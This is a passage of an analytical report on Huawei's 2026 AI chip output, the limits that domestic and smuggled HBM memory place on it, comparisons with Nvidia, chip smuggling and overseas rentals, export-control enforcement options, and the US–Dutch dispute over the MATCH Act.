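Half of them, 750,000, are Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory instead of HBM. This memory is probably similar to the low-power DRAM in phones, which CXMT can supply in quantity. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a language model reads the user's prompt. Prefill depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does, because the model processes the whole prompt together and so does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory.

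Another 430,000 are 910Cs with foreign HBM. Before the American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese firms had collected about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI estimates what was left for 2026 as follows:

1. Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. By the end of 2025 it had made 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, which contain about 6.1 million stacks.
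3. One package in five fails, so Huawei actually used up about 7.6 million.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same losses.

Smuggled memory met some of Huawei's needs in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for a further 150,000.

The last 320,000 chips are 950DTs, which combine the 950PR's logic with HBM. Memory smuggled in 2026 is enough for 80,000 of them. CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese firm, make the memory for the other 240,000.

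To estimate the supply of Chinese memory, Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. The estimate for the year is only a quarter of what twelve months at 30,000 wafers would give, because CXMT reaches that rate only in December and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Epoch AI then allocates to Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's output, which is a tenth of CXMT's.

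### From chips to H100-equivalents

These chips differ too much to compare by count, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power on paper. An Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as an H100. The 910C can't do 8-bit arithmetic directly, so its comparison uses 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's total implies that one 910C equals about 0.79 H100s.

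| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | No HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Although the 910C is older than the 950, each 910C provides more computing power because Huawei gave it much larger logic dies. Chips with foreign HBM therefore make up a third of the units but 43% of the computing power.

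Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. It makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each Nvidia chip has nearly seven times the computing power, so Nvidia's total computing power is about 26 times Huawei's. Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, Huawei's total is 6% of Nvidia's.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's AI computing production, which implies roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents for the whole country, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output. Comparing China with Nvidia alone overstates China's relative position, because Google, Amazon and AMD also have AI chips made in Taiwan.

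### What Chinese memory could support by itself

The foreign stockpile will probably run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM, smuggling and chips that do without HBM. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 121,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 200 times less than Nvidia's output. Epoch AI splits this gap in two:

Gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

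| Year | Usable HBM | Computing power per gigabyte | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | Nearly 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

"Usable" HBM is memory that ends up in working chips, so the figure of 73 reflects Nvidia's better yields as well as its larger supply. CXMT is expected to narrow the gap by putting 100,000 wafers a month into HBM by the end of 2028 and wasting fewer of them.

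The gap in computing power per gigabyte grows because of how much memory each company plans to put in its chips. Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, will have twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT but three times the memory, with 288 gigabytes compared with 96 in the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI counts for 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's main chip in 2028, Rubin Ultra, to have 256 gigabytes, slightly less than the 960DT, but more than nine times the 960DT's arithmetic speed.

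Huawei's supply of Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory could grow about twelvefold between 2026 and 2028, while its computing power grows only about eightfold, to the equivalent of just under a million Nvidia H100 chips. More memory would still help Huawei in 2028, but each gigabyte would add much less computing power for it than for Nvidia.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from memory. The 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second, so it counts as 1.2 H100s instead of half of one. By this measure, the gap with Nvidia for chips with Chinese HBM is 71 times in 2026 and 32 times in 2028. Designers have increased arithmetic speed faster than memory bandwidth for years, so a chip four years behind in both is less far behind in bandwidth.

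Bandwidth is often the better guide to how quickly a chip can generate a model's answers. By this measure, all 1.5 million of Huawei's 2026 chips together equal between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's total, which is more than 4% but still a small share.

### CXMT's slow start

CXMT planned to begin making HBM3E, the generation of HBM in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, by the end of 2026 (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*, citing Reuters). Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT had already sent samples to several Chinese companies (Hüber, *20-30 % Yield*).

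Stacking memory dies magnifies the effect of small fault rates. Suppose a stack has eight dies and fails if any one of them fails. CXMT's 25% yield then means that each die works 84% of the time, while SK Hynix's 70% yield means 96%. With twelve dies, CXMT's yield would fall to about 12% and SK Hynix's to nearly 60%. This is probably why Epoch AI expects the first 950DTs to have eight-die stacks and 96 gigabytes of memory, although Huawei also lists a 144-gigabyte version.

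CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, would normally wait for better yields before producing HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but a domestic shortage makes production worthwhile even at low yields. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the decision to start production to that shortage and to restrictions on importing critical equipment. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that CXMT could reach mass production in 2027.

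The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks high for 2026. Analysts whose notes are summarised in 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) expect Huawei to supply the 950DT in volume only at the end of the year or in early 2027. If no 950DTs arrived before January 2027, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's.

CXMT could increase HBM production faster by giving it more factory space, since HBM takes only about 9% of the company's DRAM wafers in 2026. It would need more tools for making the vertical connections in HBM, but Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that it could still buy leading tools from Japan. It would also have to give up sales of ordinary memory during a record year for the Chinese memory industry.

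Huawei has also designed its own HBM. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has twice the data pin density of the two Korean firms' current chips. Twice as many connections can deliver the same total bandwidth with each running at half the speed. That would suit a manufacturer whose DRAM is slower, though it would still have to make the dies and stack them.

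The memory shortage has already raised prices. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card in September, up 20% to 50% in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000 for the chip. At that price, Nvidia's $40,000 B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At the September price, the B300 offers more than six times as much, although that price is for a card, which includes components besides the chip.

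### How much could the inputs change the answer?

Huawei's 80% share of the foreign stockpile is an assumption. The remaining memory was enough for about 150,000 910Cs if the true share was 70%, or about 410,000 if it was 90%. That difference is large for Huawei, but it changes the company's 2026 output by only about 100,000 H100-equivalents in either direction, less than half a percent of Nvidia's output.

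The smuggling estimate is even weaker. Epoch AI converts unusual revenue at two memory distributors into gigabytes at $15 each, and calls the result highly speculative. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year (Stan 2026, *HBM smuggling*, citing The Information). If a unit is a 24-gigabyte stack, the later price is about $167 a gigabyte. The $15 assumption fits only the earlier price, so the revenue may represent far less memory than Epoch AI estimates.

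Epoch AI also tests an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Chinese firms supply to it. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, and over $400 billion at the broker's price.

The model's estimates for Nvidia are uncertain too. Early reports gave Rubin Ultra a terabyte of memory, while recent ones mention as little as 192 gigabytes. The more memory Nvidia uses in each chip, the fewer chips it can make with its share of the world's HBM. Even at the extremes of its ranges, Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times through 2028, counting only Chinese HBM.

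The outlook for 2030 depends on how fast China can build memory fabs. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by then, and some put China's total at 1.4 million wafers a month. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes 2 million wafers a month, with 30% going to HBM, and estimates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

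This calculation is much rougher because Huawei hasn't published the specifications of the chip it would be making. But 15 million H100-equivalents would be about two-thirds of Nvidia's output in 2026. Whether that is enough depends on whether China needs to match American companies or only to run very capable models on a large scale.

### Is memory or logic the tighter limit?

Patel and colleagues agree with Epoch AI that memory is a tighter limit than logic. They expected SMIC to make enough logic in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, while Huawei finished only about 805,000 chips of all kinds. They also point out that in trade talks, China asked the United States to relax controls on HBM but didn't ask for access to TSMC or for lithography tools. This is good evidence of what Chinese officials thought was scarce in 2025.

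Liang and Li, by contrast, describe 15 Chinese chip companies competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity. The yield formula from the last section gives a rough estimate of how many wafers Huawei needs for the 2026 chips in Epoch AI's model. TSMC made many of the 910C dies, so the middle column excludes them. The right-hand column shows the most SMIC would have to supply.

| Assumed yield of SMIC's 137 mm² phone chip | Wafers a month for the 950s only | Wafers a month for the 950s and all the 910Cs |
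|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,600 | 27,200 |
| 70% | 2,900 | 6,700 |
| 90% | 1,400 | 2,500 |

Estimates of China's capacity for these wafers range from under 20,000 a month to about 60,000 at SMIC alone, and Huawei has to share that capacity with other customers. Logic is the tighter limit only if yields are very poor, capacity is near the low estimate, and SMIC has to make most of the 910C dies.

The 950PR is the best argument that SMIC's wafer supply, rather than HBM, limits Huawei's production. It uses no HBM, so an HBM shortage can't stop Huawei from making more than 750,000 of them. If SMIC had plenty of spare wafers, Huawei could build more 950PRs with ordinary memory. Analysts cited by 中财网 say supply limits the 950DT more than demand does, and the same may be true of the 950PR. But ordinary memory is also scarce in 2026, packaging could be a limit, and customers need only a limited number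 of chips that are best at prefill.

HBM probably limits how many chips Huawei can make for training models and writing answers, while the supply of logic dies may help limit the total. Logic would matter more if Huawei got much more HBM. SMIC will make the 960 on the same process as the 950, so the 960 needs roughly twice as much silicon to be twice as fast. At a 70% phone-chip yield, the tenfold smuggling case would require nearly 60,000 wafers a month, about three times the low estimate of China's capacity. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figures for Chinese HBM are upper bounds if logic or packaging runs out first.

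### Other estimates and other chipmakers

Three counts of Huawei's AI chips for 2025 nearly match. Epoch AI counts 800,000, Patel and colleagues 805,000, and the research firm IDC 812,000, according to 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). Forecasts for 2026 differ more, and some count only certain chips. The table converts these forecasts using the values above.

| Forecast for 2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
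|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million of three types | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Bloomberg's sources | 600,000 910Cs, or up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends | 470,000 to 630,000 | 2% to 3% |
| CNAS, average of two forecasts | Mostly 910Cs | 390,000 | 1.7% |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs | 200,000 to 240,000 | About 1% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 950DTs | 121,000 | 0.5% |

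Bloomberg's figures come from IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). The upper end of the range assumes that every die goes into a 910C. The two lowest forecasts count only chips with Chinese-made HBM, so they estimate what China could sustain with those chips alone.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and did not foresee Huawei making 750,000 of its 950PR chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI takes its HBM wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, so agreement between the two research groups is weaker evidence than it would be if their figures were independent.

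IDC counted about 4 million AI cards sold in China in 2025. Nvidia sold 2.2 million and Chinese companies sold about 1.65 million. Huawei accounted for half of the Chinese companies' sales, Alibaba's T-Head sold 265,000 cards, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin sold about 116,000 each. IDC probably counts weaker cards that Epoch AI leaves out, since 2.2 million would be nearly half of the 4.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold worldwide.

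Huawei's Chinese rivals are growing. MetaX began mass-producing the C600 in May 2026 and says Chinese companies make the chip from start to finish, according to Ma. But Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices along with Huawei. All four need the same scarce memory, so a new chip design mostly changes which company gets it. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as its rivals expand.

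### Linking more chips together

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips through a very fast network. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384, and the full version of its Atlas 950 is supposed to join 8,192. The version Huawei showed in July 2026 joined 1,024.

All 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can send data to one another simultaneously at their full speed of 900 gigabytes a second each. Outside the rack, the speed falls to 100 gigabytes a second. Huawei can't maintain full speed between thousands of chips, so it arranges the Atlas 950 in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group, and eight groups in the system. Data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei doesn't publish figures showing how much this slows the system.

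Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement. Each consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. Spreading the experts over many chips means each chip holds fewer, and the messages between chips are small. Programmers still have to keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips.

In Huawei's simulations, a cluster of 100,000 chips used 2.75 times as much of its theoretical computing power when built from 4,000-chip systems instead of eight-chip servers (杨, 2026, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). Huawei also said that communication takes more than 40% of training time in the traditional design. Eliminating 40% of training time would make training only 1.67 times as fast, so the simulated gain requires either that communication take a much larger share or that the new design bring other improvements.

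Better networks and software can't raise a chip's output above its theoretical maximum. If Nvidia's customers used 40% of their chips' capacity, Huawei's customers could use at most 100% of theirs, or 2.5 times as much, even with perfect software. That would reduce a 26-fold gap to about 10-fold. But Epoch AI thinks Nvidia currently has the advantage, because its CUDA software is far more mature than Huawei's CANN.

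CANN may improve as more Chinese labs use it, and Huawei has made the 950 easier to program in the style CUDA developers know. But Huawei reported only 5,270 monthly active developers in September, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), far fewer than the four million CANN is sometimes said to have.

### The faster roadmap

At the same event, Huawei brought the 960DT forward from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first and scheduled the 960PR for the third quarter. It plans to release the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. If the 960DT arrives on time, Nvidia's will be about nine times as fast.

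An earlier launch doesn't give Huawei more memory. The HBM for a million 96-gigabyte 950DTs would supply only 333,000 960DTs, which together would have about two-thirds as much computing power. Huawei may still prefer the 960DTs, because developers can train a large model more easily on fewer, stronger chips. The linked system it announced for the 960 has 4,096 chips (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*), compared with 15,488 in its earlier plans.

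*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some to find that memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020. If Stan's report is right, Huawei's first big step after the stockpile runs out will depend on memory that the United States has forbidden anyone to sell it.

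## Whether the controls can hold

Much of the computing power that Chinese AI companies use comes from products that the United States has tried to keep from them. Huawei made many of its AI chips with foreign wafers and memory, smugglers have brought Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies rent others abroad. The controls also depend on allies, some of whom oppose the next round of restrictions, and on how much Chinese retaliation Washington will tolerate.

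### Wafers and memory for Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. It later made 7 nm wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and dies from those wafers turned up in Huawei's AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis has valued the wafers at roughly $500 million. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024.

If TSMC charged about $10,000 a wafer, Huawei got about 50,000 wafers. Each wafer holds about 80 whole dies of the size used in the 910C, so Huawei could have received about 4 million dies. By the end of 2025, it had made about 910,000 AI chips with stockpiled memory, and these needed about 1.5 million dies. Even if only a third of TSMC's dies worked, its failure to detect that one customer was buying for Huawei may have given Huawei the logic dies for most of those chips.

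Chinese firms bought their roughly 13 million HBM stacks legally, before the December 2024 rule. News of the American plans had come out that summer, so the firms had months to stock up. If every stack had gone into Huawei's 910C, the company could have made about 1.3 million 910Cs after packaging losses, equal to about a million H100s.

Better checks could have stopped the wafer orders, and foundries must now presume that an advanced logic chip is restricted unless there is evidence otherwise. But enforcement could not have stopped the memory purchases, and the same could be true of tools. The MATCH Act has been before Congress since April 2026 and would give allies another 150 days after it became law, so Chinese fabs have had plenty of time to stock up on machines and spare parts.

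### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time, but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up reported cases of diversion, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, which gave about 700,000.

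The reported smuggling cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If all the allegations were true, the actual total would be about 350,000 if investigators and journalists had found 80% of the smuggling, or 2.8 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI thinks the detection rate could be anywhere in that range, and its central guess is 25%, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion.

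Other estimates are lower but have wide ranges. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, where sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI built on CNAS's work, which helps explain why the three estimates overlap.

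Trade records provide a more independent check on smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on servers with as much computing power per dollar as those in the largest smuggling case, it bought the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s. But two countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and some of the servers may have held unrestricted chips.

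Documents that name particular chips show far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. So even if the controls keep China's total computing power down, they don't stop military researchers from getting a few dozen chips.

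### Charges, pleas and the Megaspeed case

Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth of the servers reached China, but they also say that most of the front company's orders went there. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when the Supermicro case became public.

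The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would have about as much computing power as 111,000 H100s. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but nobody has shown publicly that the chips went there, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

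According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which was still open on 16 November 2026. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

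Cases in which someone has admitted wrongdoing involve far fewer chips. For example, Epoch AI's figure for the company Hao Global, 1,776 H100s, comes from a plea deal.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese company has no need to smuggle a chip that it can rent in Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates how much computing power Chinese companies have from each source:

| Source | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range |
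|---|---|---|
| Chips of Chinese design | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| All | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Rented chips are the largest and least certain source in this count. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese AI models need, also came to about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk claims only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

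Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes two large rentals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025, Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s. Both deals were legal at the time. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

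Chinese companies can probably use chips rented abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because the distance delays their data. The heaviest traffic during training is between chips in the same data centre, so the engineers can be thousands of kilometres away. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

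The remote-access rule of November 2026 should cover deals of this size. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so INF Tech's rental is about seven times the rule's threshold of 12 million, and Tencent's is 45 times. Tan considers 2,300 Blackwells enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one, so the threshold is strict enough to cover rentals too small for training a new frontier model.

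But the rule seems to leave a gap inside the United States, because it applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. As Tan explains, selling chips to a company that operates in the United States isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. So a Chinese company might still be able to rent chips in Virginia that it can't rent in Johor. The defence bill could close this gap, depending on how Commerce carries out the bill's instruction to license remote access.

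Some Chinese companies may avoid renting from American data centres because American intelligence agencies can watch them more easily there. Tan considers this visibility a possible benefit of letting them rent. He also notes that the United States can use the threat of cutting off access only once.

### What each remedy can detect

Several proposed remedies would make violations easier to find, but each one would leave something out.

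| Remedy | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| More inspectors | Chips missing from the site where they should be | Where the missing chips went, or who uses the others remotely |
| Trade-data analysis | Large mismatches between countries' records | Which chips moved, or who has them |
| Location checks | A chip that can't confirm it is where its owner says | Who is using the chip, or what for |
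| Customer checks | A Chinese company that rents under its own name | A customer that conceals its real owner |
| Monitoring of data-centre use | Large training runs | Whether a model has a military purpose |

Adding enforcement staff could take effect sooner than other measures. Tan cites reviews by the US Government Accountability Office that found BIS already stretched thin in policing hardware shipments. The Justice and Commerce departments say that the Trump administration has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, and that penalties across all export-control cases have risen eighteenfold since the Biden administration. These figures don't show what share of smugglers the agencies catch.

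Staff in other countries would be especially useful because selling restricted American chips is not a crime in China, so enforcement has to happen before the chips arrive there. As the Megaspeed case shows, a count can reveal missing chips within days, but finding out what happened to them can take years.

Location checks could narrow the search. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a method in which a server at a known location sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

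Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 kilometres away, a range that includes much of China, or it could be nearby on a slow network. The method can therefore confirm that an honest owner's chip is in the right place, but it can't locate one that has moved. Inspectors would have a reason to visit if chips stopped replying.

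According to research that Ansari cites, a few dozen servers would be enough, and setting up and running the system for several years would cost less than $1 million, while the alleged cases involve billions of dollars of chips. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could answer the challenges. Making the checks resistant to a government with physical access to the chips would take more research. New requirements would also do little about chips already in China.

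Only the cloud provider can identify a customer who uses a chip remotely, and each provider sees only its own customers. Ansari points out that a company could split its work among several providers. The November rule counts data centres together if they share resources over a network, but that doesn't help BIS find rentals spread across unconnected data centres.

Providers can also examine how customers use their chips without reading the customers' data. In one set of tests, software identified AI training correctly 95% of the time from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the customers in those tests were not trying to hide their activity, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who are.

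### Why the allies control less

The Netherlands and Japan have strong commercial reasons to restrict fewer tools than the United States does. China recently accounted for about a third of annual sales at both ASML and Tokyo Electron. As CNAS explains, even governments that share American concerns face a coordination problem, because none wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market.

Allies also doubt that Washington has settled on a policy. Successive administrations asked them to tighten their controls, and they largely cooperated. Then President Trump imposed tariffs on them and approved sales of some AI chips to China, while Congress drafted stricter limits on chipmaking tools. CNAS thinks this has made export controls look negotiable.

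The United States has tried both rewards and threats to get allies to adopt export controls similar to its own. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the exemptions in the December 2024 rule as a way to reward countries like Japan and the Netherlands for doing so. The MATCH Act would instead give them a deadline.

American supporters of the bill reply that the existing gaps hurt American companies without keeping the tools from China. CSET warns that if American firms can't sell a machine but a foreign rival can, China will buy it from the rival.

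The argument that exemptions for allies take sales from American companies applies better to Japan than to the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research, so a Japanese exemption can take sales from them. No American company makes lithography machines that compete with ASML's, so ASML's sales to China cost American toolmakers little. Those sales may even help American toolmakers, because a fab that buys a lithography machine also needs etching and deposition tools. The case for restricting ASML therefore depends on what its machines let China make.

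### Servicing as leverage

ASML's Chinese customers have bought its machines for years and still need parts and repairs for them, so the Dutch government could affect their production long after the last sale by restricting these. According to CNAS, experts believe China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running without parts and repairs.

American engineers have needed a licence to support advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022, but ASML has continued to service machines in China with non-American staff. The MATCH Act would require a licence for this work too. CNAS says the original bill would have cut off imports, servicing and technical support for SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and would have extended the controls to Hua Hong and CXMT for the first time.

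Threatening to withhold servicing is useful because a government can restrict it gradually and restore it later. A full cutoff, though, would give Chinese fabs a strong reason to train their own repair staff and make their own parts, and suppliers would lose influence as the fabs succeeded. Servicing visits also let engineers see where machines are, which customs records don't show. But CNAS argues that Chinese engineers use what they learn from these visits to build local tools.

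Nobody outside the fabs and their suppliers knows how quickly production would fall, so it is hard to judge how strong this threat is.

### The Dutch answer to the MATCH Act

In October 2026, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* reported that the bill put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, nearly all the sales ASML expects in China in 2026. JPMorgan analysts expected a loss of about half that amount.

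The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and economic harm, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Dutch already restrict some of ASML's sales to China, so they are partly defending their right to decide which sales to restrict.

On 26 November, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He also warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill became law (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). That now looks exaggerated, because the bill's December text exempts foreign-owned fabs in China and requires licences for servicing instead of banning it.

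The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the United States could undermine the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought support from other European countries and, beside President Macron in Paris, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise". ASML warned of Chinese retaliation.

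Congress added the bill to its defence package anyway. If it becomes law, the Netherlands will probably have to make some concessions, because the whole chip supply chain depends on American technology and ASML can't remove it quickly. But the original bill let the administration cite national security to allow more time for talks, and an administration that wanted good relations with Beijing or The Hague might use any such waiver generously. Washington would also need Dutch officials to help enforce the rules, and they might be less willing to help if they had no say in them.

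### China's countermeasures

China can retaliate because it dominates the supply of several materials that other countries need, including gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips, fibre optics and infrared equipment. Tan puts China's share of the world's magnet production at 93%.

Some of the next table's Chinese measures answered chip controls, while others answered tariffs or other disputes.

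| Date | What came first | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium |
| December 2024 | American controls on HBM and more tools | A ban on exports of gallium and germanium to the United States |
| April 2025 | American tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made with them |
| October 2025 | American ownership rule, and more tariffs | Much broader controls on rare earths |
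| October 2025 | Dutch intervention at Nexperia | A ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant |
| August 2026 | American restrictions on Chinese companies | Tighter drone export controls, and other measures |

The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) adds that in December 2024 China also restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users. The consulting firm thought Beijing was holding back some measures until it saw what President-elect Trump would do.

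The broader controls of October 2025 resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China claimed authority over some goods made abroad with small amounts of its rare earths, including some for advanced chipmaking. For years it had criticised the United States for regulating other countries' trade in this way.

Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips for cars and other products. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order that let it block or reverse the company's decisions, because it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. China responded by banning exports from the Chinese plant that packages most of Nexperia's chips, and within weeks carmakers warned of stoppages. China allowed exports for civilian use again as part of its truce with the United States, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

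This dispute showed how quickly a shortage of very cheap chips can put pressure on a government, although it was not mainly about advanced chips. Carmakers needed parts worth a few cents, and the supplier countries' advantage in 3 nm chips did not help them get those parts.

### What the truce did to American rules

Tan says that the United States suspended its ownership rule for subsidiaries of listed companies partly in return for access to rare earths, on which China had broadened its controls. The one-year truce also suspended the new Chinese controls, but Tan regards it as a tactical pause. The United States had made a similar concession earlier when it allowed the H20 sales that Lutnick linked to a magnet deal.

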